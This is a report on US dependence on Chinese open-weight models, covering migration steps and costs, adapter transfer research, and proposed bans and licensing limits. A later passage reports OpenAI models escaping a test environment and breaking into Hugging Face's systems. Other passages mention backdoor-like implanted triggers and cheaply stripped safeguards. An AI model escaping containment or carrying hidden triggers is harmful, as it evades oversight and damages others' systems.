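Most of the money for Western open-weight models comes from companies that expect to earn it back through other products and services. Nvidia sells the chips that run the models. Amazon offers Ergo through its model-hosting service, Bedrock. Millward (2026) reports in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* that Amazon is also previewing a faster version on its newest chips, which produces 2,200 output tokens per second instead of about 400. Thinking Machines sells access to its fine-tuning service,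 Tinker. Ai2, by contrast, is a nonprofit, and in Switzerland a public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and code.

Startups without another business have had more trouble raising money. Mark McQuade, the chief executive of Arcee, said, "Every tier-one VC pretty much said no," according to PYMNTS's *AI Startups Try to Counter Chinese Models as VC Interest Wanes* (2026), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report. Jason Warner of Poolside, another American developer of open-weight models, said demand for a capable American open model is vast.

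Customers may want a model even if investors see no way to profit from it, since a permissive license lets any hosting company sell access without paying the publisher. Several companies already sell access to Meta's Muse Glimmer on these terms. Meta can afford to forgo that revenue, but a startup whose only product is the model may not be able to.

Nathan Lambert has argued since 2025 that the United States should treat open models as research infrastructure. Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models* makes the case for the ATOM Project, his campaign for American open models. It argues that AI researchers increasingly build on Chinese models and that the country publishing the standard models gains influence over the research. By its count in August 2025, at least five Chinese labs were releasing models at least as good as the best American one, while Meta was the only major American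 contender.

The project calls for at least one, and preferably several, American labs that work on open models and each have 10,000 or more leading chips. The labs would release models in a full range of sizes, along with the training data, code and intermediate checkpoints. Lambert warns against dividing the money among many small projects, because none would have enough computing power to build a leading model.

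Renting 10,000 chips at an assumed $2 an hour each would cost about $175 million a year. That would have been a reasonable entry price in 2025, when the leading open models had 200 billion to more than 600 billion weights, according to Lambert. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about five times the upper figure, so staying at the frontier probably costs much more now.

Replacing the small models that most derivatives use would cost far less. A thousand chips could run the training computation for a model like Qwen2.5-7B in a little over three weeks, for about $1.1 million at the same price. The full cost would be higher, because a publisher also has to prepare data, pay researchers and cover failed runs. Developers often train good small models on the outputs of a large one, so the publisher would also need a strong large model. Google, Meta, Nvidia and Amazon all have one, and any of them could afford to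 release a new set of small models every few months, as Alibaba has done.

Whether Western publishers will offer replacements is a business decision. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) describes the long-term future of open models as depending more on economics than on ability. It predicts that companies will increasingly use them for repetitive tasks, and that success there will attract more investment in efficient, specialized models. Airbnb uses Qwen for this kind of repetitive work, so Western publishers would have a commercial reason to compete for it.

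## What it takes to replace a base model

A company can replace a base model quickly in most uses, but replacing one that it has trained heavily and built into a larger system can take months. The best direct evidence comes from DoorDash, which told the House committees that it could take up to six months to replace one embedded Chinese model but that it could move most of its other uses almost immediately. Downloading different weights takes minutes, and the rest of the time goes into training and testing the new model and rewriting the software around it.

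### A migration step by step

A company that wants to replace Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in a customer-support assistant first has to find every place where it uses the model. ComplexDiscovery reports that the House committees asked DoorDash for a similar inventory, covering every Chinese model it had evaluated or used since January 2025, even in testing. Searching code and settings files for "Qwen" finds the obvious uses but misses renamed derivatives and suppliers' products that don't disclose their base model. The company also has to look for indirect uses, such as using a Qwen model to grade another model's answers or write its training data.

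The company then picks a few Western candidates that suit its hardware, languages and license needs, and tests them on its own requests. It fine-tunes the most promising one on the same examples it used before. This usually takes several runs, because the learning rate that worked for Qwen may not work for the new model. If the company also used reinforcement learning, it has to repeat that too.

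The next step is to adapt the prompts and the software that connects the model to outside tools. Each model family has its own format for marking the start and end of a message and for requesting a tool, and software that looks up a customer's order, for example, has to recognize those requests. OpenAI's gpt-oss puts its reasoning, tool requests and final answers in separate channels, which a program written for Qwen2.5 would not be designed to read. Engineers also tend to add instructions that correct one model's habits, and these may not suit its replacement.

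The company can now compress the new weights and tune the serving software, for instance by choosing how many requests to process at once. If the new model doesn't fit on the existing machine, the company needs a bigger machine. One interviewee told Fortune that a company might pay, for example, $30,000 for a computer that runs such models. Later tests should use the compressed copy, because the censorship in the smaller R1 1776 returned only after compression.

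An average test score can hide many changed answers. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) moved models that tag films according to one person's taste from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B. Retraining raised average accuracy from 54.3% to 56.7%, but the new models mistagged 21% of the films that the old ones had tagged correctly. Out of 1,000 films, that is roughly 114 new mistakes and 138 corrections. Some answers would probably change even if a company retrained the same base, because training is partly random. But the higher average doesn't help a customer who relied on one of the 114 answers, so a company replacing its base model needs to compare individual answers as well as averages.

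Rare failures show up only in real traffic, so the company can send each request to both models for a while and show customers only the old model's answer. It can then gradually move customers to the new model. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 requests would appear about eight times a day in an assistant as busy as Airbnb's, which handles 80,000 exchanges a day. At 500 requests a day, it would appear about once every 20 days.

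Downloaded weights make it easier to replace a base model, because the old model keeps working throughout the migration. Users of closed models don't have that assurance. In 2026, Anthropic's Fable was unavailable for three weeks after the US government tried to restrict it to American citizens, which pushed many companies to experiment with open-weight alternatives, according to The Economist's *AI labs in the US are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*.

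Finally, the company retires the old model. It deletes the weights and adapters from its servers, removes them from the scripts that set up new machines, and updates its bill of materials.

### What carries over

| Asset | Reusable on the new base? |
|---|---|
| Training examples | Yes, after reformatting |
| Evaluation questions and past customer requests | Yes |
| Reward functions that check a result, such as whether a program passes its tests | Yes |
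| Reward models built on the old base | They still work, but they keep the old base in use |
| Prompts | Partly |
| Code that reads the model's tool requests | Often needs changes |
| Adapters and fine-tuned weights | No, with the limited exceptions below |
| Compressed copies and serving settings | No |

DeepSeek used one set of training examples to make distilled Qwen and Llama models that reason step by step, which shows how well such examples carry over between base models. A company that kept its training data can therefore rebuild most of its work on another base. If it kept only the finished weights, it first has to recover the data from the old model.

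### Why an adapter fits only one base

In an adapter, the matrix *A* picks out certain patterns in a layer's input vector *x*, and *B* turns them into a correction to the layer's output. Suppose the second number in *x* is high in Qwen whenever a customer is angry. Training could set *A* to pick out that number and *B* to make an apology more likely. In a Llama model, the second number might be high when the text contains a date, so the same adapter would make the model more likely to apologize whenever a date appears. Real models spread such signals over many numbers, but an adapter moved to a different base model would still respond to the wrong signals.

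Often the adapter doesn't fit the new model. The vectors in Qwen2.5-7B have 3,584 numbers and those in Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096, so the adapter's matrices have the wrong dimensions. Even a newer model from the same family can be incompatible. Qwen3-1.7B has 28 layers, for example, while Qwen3.5-2B has 24. Alibaba also changed attention, the operation that combines information from different tokens, in three quarters of the newer model's layers. The variant in those layers requires less computation and uses different matrices, so an adapter for the old attention matrices can't be applied there.

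Adapters can lose accuracy even when the new base model has the same dimensions as the old one. Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 has the same design as Qwen3-4B, but further training changed its weights. When Chen and colleagues copied the old film-tagging adapters onto it, accuracy fell from 58.9% to 51.6%.

An adapter made for a base model can still improve an updated version of that model. In *ReLoRA*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B further on biomedical papers, then on product reviews, computer science papers and news. At every stage, an adapter made for the original model did worse than it had before, but the updated model did better with it than without it.

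### Attempts to move adapters

One approach translates between the two models' vectors. Dinh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GRAFT*, run the same text through both models and record the vectors that reach each layer in two tables, *X*ₒₗₐ and *X*ₙₑᵥᵥ. They then find a matrix *T* for which

*X*ₙₑᵥᵥ *T* ≈ *X*ₒₗₐ

and replace *A* with *AT*ᵀ, so that the adapter receives something close to the vectors it trained on. *T* depends only on the two bases, so one calculation serves every adapter.

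This gave a better starting point than random adapter weights on most of the tasks tested, but each adapter still needed training on the new task. The two base models were also closely related, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a version of it that accepts images.

Xu and colleagues instead adjust the strength of the old adapter and combine it with the change in the base model. On a test of sorting newsgroup posts by topic, simply adding the two gave 35.6% accuracy, while nearly doubling the adapter's strength and adding only 60% of the base's change gave 77.2%. The method subtracts the old base's weights from the new base's, so it suits an update to one model better than a move from Qwen to Llama.

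Other methods calculate a new adapter from the weights alone. *Cross-LoRA* (Xia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) moved an adapter from Qwen2.5-1.5B to Llama 3.2 3B without training data. The method takes about 20 minutes on an ordinary graphics card. Accuracy on a set of science questions rose from 68.4% to 70.7%, almost the same as with an adapter trained directly on Llama.

That result is weaker than it looks, because directly trained adapters improved scores by less than 1% on average across the main tests, leaving very little skill to transfer. Chen and colleagues tried a similar method, LoRASuite, on film tagging, where adapters matter much more. They moved adapters from Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini using their own version of the method, because the published code did not support those models. Accuracy with the transferred adapters was 8.9%, compared with 26.3% for Phi-4-mini with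 no adapter and 57.2% after retraining.

The most reliable way to move an adapter is to train a new one on the old model's answers. *Trans-LoRA* (Wang, 2024) does this with synthetic prompts, because a company that hosts adapters may not be allowed to keep its clients' data. *Heirloom* uses stored film descriptions without the user's tags. For each film, the old model gives probabilities for 15 tags, and the new adapter learns to match them. This avoids comparing the models' vocabularies, which have about 152,000 and 248,000 tokens.

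| Film tagging, Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Old model with the user's adapter | 58.9% |
| New model without an adapter | 34.3% |
| New model with a general film-tagging adapter | 46.7% |
| Adapter trained on the old model's answers about stored films | 59.5% |
| Adapter trained on the old model's answers about invented films | 56.7% |
| Adapter retrained on the user's own tags | 61.2% |

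These results are good, but they cover only a narrow task, small models and upgrades within one publisher's family. They don't show that a coding agent could move from Kimi to Ergo the same way.

Copying the old model's answers also copies its faults. Chen and colleagues found that their method tended to preserve the old model's wrong answers as well as its correct ones. A company leaving Qwen because it distrusts Alibaba should therefore retrain on its original data instead, if it still has them.

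### DoorDash's estimate and actual migrations

DoorDash's six-month estimate was for replacing a single model embedded in a larger system, according to IANS. Bot Mutiny gives the estimate as "up to six months," which makes it an upper limit. It was a prediction, not the length of a finished migration, and the published accounts don't name the model or give the number of engineers. A company under investigation might give a low estimate to show that it doesn't depend on Chinese models, or a high one to show that a ban would hurt it.

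The exact number matters less than the difference between the two kinds of use. If a feature only sends a prompt to a model and displays the answer, engineers can switch models by changing the model name, adjusting the prompt and running some tests. Replacing a model that other programs rely on takes every step above and may also require changes to each of those programs.

The startup Lindy is the clearest case of a completed switch, though it switched from an American model to a Chinese one. NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) reports that Anthropic had been Lindy's largest expense, more than its payroll for over two dozen employees. Lindy's chief executive called DeepSeek-V4 "10x cheaper", which makes the reported savings of millions of dollars plausible. If 25 employees earned an average of $150,000, the Anthropic bill was at least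 $3.75 million a year, and cutting it by 90% would save about $3.4 million.

Lindy did not say how long the migration took, and no company appears to have published the time and cost of moving a product from Llama to Qwen. Llama's decline and Qwen's rise suggest that many developers changed their default model, but they may have started new projects on Qwen without converting old ones.

A cheap replacement can cost more in labor than it saves. Jon Gordner, who runs the startup Comment.io, told NPR that a cheaper model wasn't worth it if his company had to spend two or three more weeks fixing the model's mistakes. The same reasoning applies to a Western replacement that is slightly worse than Qwen at a company's task.

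### A cost example

A hypothetical company has two products built on a Chinese model. One summarizes support tickets by prompting the model, without changing its weights. The other is an agent that the company has trained heavily on its own examples and with reinforcement learning. Every entry in the table is an assumption or follows from one. The six-month figure for the agent is the upper end of DoorDash's estimate.

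| | Prompted model | Heavily trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | 2 engineers for 2 weeks | 5 engineers for 6 months |
| Labor cost, at $1,000 per working day | $20,000 | $650,000 |
| Retraining | None | 64 chips for 30 days |
| Retraining cost, at $2 per chip per hour | $0 | $92,000 |
| Running the new model alongside the old one | 2 chips for 2 weeks | 16 chips for 8 weeks |
| Cost of the parallel run | $1,300 | $43,000 |
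| **One-time total** | **About $21,000** | **About $785,000** |
| Input tokens per day | 100 million | 2 billion |
| Extra running cost per year | About $4,000 | About $80,000 |

The last row uses the hosted prices of DeepSeek V4 Flash ($0.14 per million input tokens) and Meta's Muse Glimmer ($0.25). It leaves out output tokens, and a company that hosts its own trained model would have different costs.

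Labor makes up 83% of the agent's one-time cost. Doubling the price of chips would raise the total by only 17%, while finishing in three months would save $325,000. Retraining a simple adapter is cheaper still. Xu and colleagues assume it takes about four hours on one Nvidia A100 chip, or $8 at the price used here. A hosting company with 2,000 adapters would pay only about $16,000 for computing, but it would also have to test 2,000 products.

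The choice of replacement can affect costs more than the migration itself, because a company pays for the migration once but pays running costs every year. Switching to GPT-5.5, for which OpenAI charged $5.00 per million input tokens in July 2026, would add about $177,000 a year in running costs for the summaries and $3.5 million for the agent. A company that had chosen a Chinese model to save money would lose those savings.

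### The comparison with Huawei and ZTE

The chairmen of the two House committees compare Chinese models to telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE. The House Intelligence Committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later funded a $5 billion program to "rip and replace" it. According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the chairmen warn that removing entrenched Chinese models would likewise take several years and cost taxpayers billions.

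The comparison overstates the difficulty for a single company. A carrier has to buy new radios and send crews to install them on towers, whereas an engineer can replace the weights on a thousand servers remotely. The chairmen's own report says that replacing derivatives "can take months of work", which is closer to DoorDash's upper estimate than to a process lasting years.

The comparison with telecom equipment is more convincing when it comes to finding the models. The chairmen argue that tracing derivatives is far harder than locating equipment. Carriers bought their radios, so they had invoices and knew which towers to visit. Airbnb and DoorDash never paid a Chinese developer, and anyone can rename a model and build it into another product. Composer 2 supports the chairmen's argument, because its Chinese base became known only through an oversight by Cursor.

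The total cost is unknown because nobody has counted the products involved. At the cost in the example, the chairmen's $5 billion would pay to replace about 6,400 heavily trained agents or 234,000 prompted models. The American economy could plausibly contain several thousand such agents, so the figure is not absurd as a national total. Taxpayers might not have to pay it, though, because Airbnb and DoorDash can afford their own migrations, whereas many of the carriers were small and rural.

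### Why the ecosystem may switch more slowly

Nobody can order the thousands of people who publish derivatives to stop using Qwen, the way a company can order its engineers. Each of them benefits from using the same base as everyone else, because other people's adapters, compressed copies, tutorials and bug fixes work with it. A new base lacks most of these at first, so developers have a reason to wait until others have switched. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes a feedback loop in which wide adoption of Chinese models leads to further development, which leads to more adoption.

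Replacing a base model takes longer when derivatives are built on other derivatives. A developer who fine-tuned someone else's fine-tune of Qwen can either wait for that person to move to a new base or redo both steps. Waiting won't work if that person has abandoned the model. If three developers in a chain each need six months and each waits for the previous one, the last finishes after 18 months.

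Earlier changes of the default base model took one to two years. In Lambert and Brand's data, Meta's share of new derivatives fell from 44% in August 2024 to 11% in February 2026, halving about every nine months. If Qwen's share fell from 69% at the same rate, it would still be about 17% after 18 months. Hosted traffic shifted faster. Llama dropped out of OpenRouter's ten most-used open-weight models within a year.

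Developers made those changes voluntarily, moving to models they found better, cheaper or more convenient. A Western model family would probably need the same advantages, including frequent releases in many sizes, to displace Qwen as quickly. A legal deadline could speed up the change among companies subject to it, but would have less effect on anonymous uploaders and developers abroad.

The old base also remains in use long after developers stop choosing it for new work. Qwen passed Llama in total downloads in September 2025, when each had about 325 million. By March 2026, Llama had gained another 152 million downloads, although Meta had released no new Llama generation since April 2025.

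## Laws, licenses and export limits that could force a change

As of early December 2026, no federal law stopped an American company from building a product on Qwen or Kimi. Building on Chinese models could become harder if the United States restricted their use, China restricted their export, or the publishers closed new models or tightened their licenses. Downloaded weights would keep running in every case, because they are files on the user's own computers, but using them could become illegal. The effects on new releases and derivatives would depend on which of these changes occurred.

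| | Copies already downloaded | New releases | Derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| American ban on use | Still work, but using them could be illegal | Off limits to American companies, available elsewhere | Depends on the legal definition of a Chinese model |
| Chinese export limits | Unaffected | Weights of the restricted models stay in China | Existing ones unaffected, but with no newer version of the base to move to |
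| Closed models or stricter licenses | Keep their original license | Available only as a paid service or on new terms | Old ones keep their terms, new ones take on the new terms |

### American restrictions in force

Existing American bans mainly cover government use. Texas, New York and Virginia barred DeepSeek from state government devices in early 2025. The defense authorization act President Trump signed in December 2025 requires the Pentagon to keep DeepSeek's AI off its systems. None of these rules prevents Airbnb from running Qwen for its customers.

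*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes the American approach as a mix of procurement bans, technical defenses against distillation and support for domestic competitors. The Chinese state media article *As Washington restricts Chinese AI technology, American startups are picking up the bill* (李, 2026) refers to a "U.S. Deepseek ban", although private companies were still free to use DeepSeek's weights.

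Officials who want to go further often mention the Commerce Department's Entity List of foreign organizations that Americans may not supply with controlled goods, such as advanced chips, without a license. In 2025 the department considered adding several Chinese AI labs, according to an Axios report cited in *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). The list restricts what Americans send to a company, not what they download from it, so the article overstates the effect of a listing when it describes it as effectively blocking American access to a lab's technology.

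Zhipu AI, also called Z.ai, has been on the US Entity List since January 2025, yet its GLM-5.2 gained users faster than any other model that the hosting company Vercel tracked in 2026, according to 虎嗅网's *中国开放权重与美国AI产业* (2026). A listing is more likely to affect a developer's future models than its existing ones, because it makes American chips harder to get.

Treasury sanctions could be much stricter, since Americans generally can't pay a sanctioned company or deal in its property. Federal law exempts "informational materials" from many sanctions orders, but whether published weights qualify is unsettled.

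### The distillation accusation

The administration threatened both measures in July 2026, after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling American models on a large scale. Uren (2026) reports in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". Uren thought new listings seemed certain. By mid-October, according to Zhou, the administration had made none in response to the accusations.

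Several researchers doubted that distillation could explain K3. Kratsios had named Anthropic's Claude Fable as the source, but Anthropic restored public access to Fable only on July 1, about two weeks before K3 appeared. Nathan Lambert and Braden Hancock, a co-founder of Snorkel AI, both thought that was too little time, according to 华侨网's *美國近200家初創企業聯名上書特朗普* (2026). However, Moonshot could have collected Fable's answers before Anthropic suspended access. Dean Ball of OpenAI, which had no commercial reason to defend Moonshot, also doubted that distillation explained K3's performance.

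In April, House Republicans sought sanctions on Chinese companies that copy American models, according to PYMNTS's *Chinese AI Firms Could Face Penalties for Copying US Models*. American developers are also acting on their own. Zhou reports that Anthropic stopped users from editing the conversation history, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning. If Chinese labs depend heavily on extracted reasoning, defenses like this could slow their new releases without affecting models already published.

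### Disclosure and the House recommendations

In November, the administration was considering requiring companies that used Chinese models to say so on their websites, to discourage use of the models without banning them. The Treasury Department and Kratsios's office had discussed the plan, according to a Reuters story reproduced in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). It was unclear whether the idea was gaining support or would become a formal rule.

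The disclosure plan would apply to companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Airbnb replied that most of its AI uses American models and that it runs open versions of any Chinese ones through approved American providers, as 商傳媒 reports in *防堵技術滲透 川普政府擬強制美企公開是否採用中國AI模型* (2026). A simple website notice would reveal little about the extent of use, because a company that uses Qwen to sort a few internal documents could post the same notice as one that runs its customer support on Qwen.

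The chairmen of the two House committees published their own proposals on November 20. Smalley counts 12 recommendations, including an American open-weight program, a standard for determining where models come from, an AI bill of materials and regular testing of Chinese models. The chairmen also want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, such as power grids.

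On the same day, the chairmen asked Trump to give American open-weight developers access to federal computing resources and to have agencies use those developers' products, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. They made the request hours after Trump returned from a friendly meeting with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, which suggests they want to go further than the White House currently does.

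Their recommendations have no legal force unless Congress passes them or the administration adopts them under its existing powers. A separate bill would promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, but these measures alone would not make any company switch. The bill was advancing in September, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

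| Measure | Status | Effect on a private company that uses Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on DeepSeek in state governments and the Pentagon | In force | None in its ordinary private business |
| Zhipu's Entity List entry | In force | None, and it can still download Zhipu's models |
| Sanctions or Entity List entries over distillation | Threatened in July 2026 | Depends on the company listed and the type of order |
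| Website disclosure | Under discussion in November 2026 | A public notice, with no duty to switch |
| American open-weight program and provenance standard | House recommendations | More alternatives, and possibly new records to keep |
| Exclusion from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure | House recommendation | Replacement in those uses |

Under a 2018 law, federal agencies can't contract with a company that uses certain Huawei or ZTE equipment as a substantial part of any system, even if the equipment has nothing to do with the contract. A similar rule for Chinese AI models could make a contractor remove Qwen from its whole business. If the rule covered only the contract work, the contractor could keep Qwen for everything else.

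### When a derivative counts as Chinese

Any rule on Chinese models also has to define when a derivative is Chinese. Published accounts of the disclosure plan and the House recommendations don't give a precise test. The disclosure plan would cover Airbnb, which customizes Qwen, so officials apparently count at least some fine-tuned models as Chinese. The House Homeland Security Committee's report warns of models that people adapt, rename and build into other products, which suggests a definition based on the original model a derivative comes from.

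A rule could also use the amount of further training. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI, a company that modifies a model takes on a provider's legal duties for the modified version if the changes took more than a third of the computation used for the original. The table applies that threshold and three other possible definitions to well-known American models.

| A model is Chinese if... | Airbnb's customized Qwen | Cursor's Composer 2 | Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra |
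|---|---|---|---|
| a Chinese company did the final training | No | No | No |
| it descends from Chinese weights and further training took no more than a third of the original computation | Probably | No | No |
| it descends from Chinese weights at all | Yes | Yes | No |
| it descends from Chinese weights or learned from text a Chinese model wrote | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Composer 2 falls outside the computation test because Cursor did most of the computation behind it. A behavior implanted in Kimi could still have survived Cursor's training, so the test would be a poor guide to security. The broadest definition would restrict too much, because it would also cover Nemotron, one of the American models that could replace Qwen.

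Descent from Chinese weights is the most workable definition of the four, because investigators with access to a model's weights can check it with the independence tests described earlier.

### What a ban could do about existing copies

A ban would be easiest to enforce against companies that host models for others. They could remove Kimi and DeepSeek from their catalogs in a day, and their customers would have to choose another model. Hugging Face is an American company, so an order that covered it could make Qwen and its derivatives harder to find in other countries too, although Alibaba's ModelScope and private copies would remain.

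The government would have much more trouble finding copies on company servers. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls work only at certain chokepoints. Hosting companies and chip suppliers are plausible chokepoints for Chinese models, but a laptop that already holds Qwen3-4B is not.

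Earlier American bans often spared existing users. In 2024, the Commerce Department banned sales of Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus program, and later updates to it, but did not penalize people who kept using it. The government's December 2025 restrictions on Chinese drones covered new foreign-made models and components. A similar rule for AI would not affect the many existing products built on Qwen2.5. It would also be less effective than the Kaspersky ban, because antivirus software quickly becomes outdated without updates, while a model that sorts support tickets can run unchanged for years.

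### Beijing's possible export limits

China could also cut off the supply of new models. In July 2026, Reuters reported that officials led by China's Ministry of Commerce had discussed limiting overseas access to the country's most advanced models. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai took part in the talks, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Concern about American models such as Anthropic's Mythos had strengthened the push to protect Chinese ones.

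The officials discussed limits on both open and closed models, according to *China Could Restrict Global Access to Alibaba and ByteDance AI Models* (2026). They also considered making the leak or theft of AI technology a national security offense and restricting who can fund Chinese AI startups. The limits might apply only to future models, and the government might not adopt them.

By early December, the talks had not visibly reduced releases. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 on July 27, as planned, and those of K3.1 Pro on November 4. Alibaba published Qwen3.8-Flash-Next in August. The House report of November 20 still described export limits as something Beijing had "reportedly considered".

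Uren expects Beijing to become less willing to allow such releases as the models get better at hacking. Users can quickly remove the safeguards from open-weight models, so a publisher can't prevent misuse by training a model to refuse. But open models also help Chinese companies win users abroad, which the government has encouraged. According to the House report, China's cabinet, the State Council, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence".

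Limits on only the most advanced models would barely affect most derivatives, because developers usually build on small models. They would matter more to customers of hosting services and to companies such as Cursor that build on very large bases. In early December, switching to the best American open-weight model would have set these users back by roughly three months of progress. If Beijing also stopped releases of small models, makers of derivatives would lose their usual source of new bases but keep the ones they already have.

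### Closed flagships and stricter licenses

Publishers can restrict supply without government involvement. Bloomberg reported that Alibaba did not release the weights of Qwen4-Max when it launched the model in mid-November 2026. Customers can use the model only as a service, so nobody outside Alibaba can build derivatives from its weights.

This is not evidence that Beijing's talks have taken effect, because Alibaba had already kept Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max closed in 2025. Throughout that time it published smaller Qwen models and gained most of the market for derivatives. Keeping one expensive flagship closed therefore does little to reduce the supply of base models, and closing the small models would reduce it far more.

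Some Chinese developers describe openness as a commercial choice for now. Zixuan Li, a product director at Z.ai, said in November 2025 that it was "necessary to be open right now" to get people to use the company's models, according to Uren. That reason weakens as a company becomes established abroad. According to the House committees, Chinese developers are losing a lot of money and have begun trying to earn more from their models.

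Publishers can also charge large customers while leaving a model free for everyone else. The House report notes that new Chinese licenses require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Earlier Chinese and American licenses had similar terms. Alibaba's license for the largest Qwen2.5 model required companies with more than 100 million monthly users to ask for permission, and Meta's Llama license set the threshold at 700 million.

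A new license doesn't change the terms of an old release. Alibaba published Qwen3 under Apache 2.0, which grants "perpetual" and "irrevocable" rights, so users who follow the license can keep using and modifying those models even if Alibaba charges for every later Qwen model. Anyone who builds on a later model accepts that model's terms.

Some uploaders put a different license on a derivative, so its users may not see the base model's terms. A large company could download a derivative labeled Apache 2.0 without realizing that the base model's license requires a separate agreement with the Chinese publisher.

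### The startups' case against a ban

On July 22, 2026, nearly 200 startups and other organizations wrote to Trump, Kratsios and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick through a new group called the Little Tech Association. The signers included the startup funder Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton. They argued that the United States needs excellent open models of its own and continued access to those available worldwide, IT之家 reports in *200家硅谷初创联名反对白宫政府封禁中国开源AI模型* (2026). The letter specifically asked for access to Qwen 3.8 and Kimi K3.

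The signers argue that a ban would raise startups' costs, entrench large AI companies and leave foreign competitors free to use the same models. They compare the extra cost to a tax on intelligence. *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes them as warning that a ban would kill hundreds of startups and hand the market to Anthropic. The group's executive director, Harry Godfrey, asked policymakers for targeted safeguards instead.

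Nearly half of the startups surveyed had built products directly on Chinese open-weight models, according to the letter, as reported by 虎嗅网. That share is believable for startups that join such a campaign but, judging by Ramp's spending data, probably too high for American businesses in general. The cost of a ban would also depend on the replacement. A startup forced to buy GPT-5.5 at July prices would have paid about 36 times as much per input token as for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Meta's Muse Glimmer, released a month after the letter, costs less than twice as much as DeepSeek V4 Flash.

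Two days later, larger companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Palantir, argued more broadly in a letter that "premature restrictions" on open-weight models could undermine competition and drive more users to Chinese systems, as Chow (2026) reports in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*. Microsoft, which hosts the letter, counted more than 270 signers by August 3, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits*. OpenAI signed after publication, while Anthropic had not signed by July 28. Many signers sell chips, hosting or software for open models, so they stand to gain from wider use of these models.

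Uren gives a security reason to keep Chinese models available. In July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack, the safeguards on leading closed models blocked the work because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The company instead ran the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on its own hardware, which kept sensitive data in-house, and analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. An American open-weight model of similar ability could have done the same job, so the case is mainly a reason not to ban Chinese models before such an alternative exists.

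### The House chairmen's case for restrictions

The chairmen argue that waiting will make Chinese models harder to remove, as happened with Huawei equipment and with drones from the Chinese company DJI. They believe Beijing wants foreign companies to become dependent, citing researchers at a Chinese state academy who described a strategy of cheap exports combined with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". They add that state funds and subsidized computing help Chinese developers charge prices that American companies struggle to match. Once foreign customers depend on the models, publishers can raise prices or Beijing can withhold new versions.

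This argument is stronger for new releases than for existing ones. Moonshot can charge more for its next model, but nobody can take Qwen3 away from Airbnb. People's Daily Online's *Why Chinese open-source AI models are indispensable to U.S. tech players* (2026) interprets the startups' letter as a sign of confidence in Chinese open models, but the chairmen could equally see it as evidence of dependence.

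The chairmen also worry about misuse. In their report, they cite a finding that Zhipu's latest model could build complete cyberattacks on its own, and note that removing its safeguards costs a few thousand dollars. They also say that someone used a hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model to break into South Korean banks in the fall of 2026. But restricting American businesses would not stop criminals from downloading the weights elsewhere, and the startups argue that a ban on American use would not stop the models from spreading.

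The possibility that a model has an implanted behavior is a better reason to limit its use, because a power company that doesn't run the model can't be harmed by a trigger in its own copy. It supports excluding Chinese models from sensitive systems more than it supports a general ban, and the chairmen's main recommendations reflect that distinction. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Smalley that companies and utilities will ignore security to save money, which supports a binding rule over voluntary guidance.

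The chairmen propose making American alternatives cheaper to address the startups' concern about cost. They accept in their report that no American open-weight model matches Chinese ones on both price and performance. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* instead proposes a legal safe harbor for open weights. Safe harbors protect companies from some liability if they meet set conditions, so one could encourage American publishers to release more models without requiring public money. Neither federal computing nor a safe harbor would help a startup whose product runs on Kimi until an American publisher releases a model that can replace Kimi.
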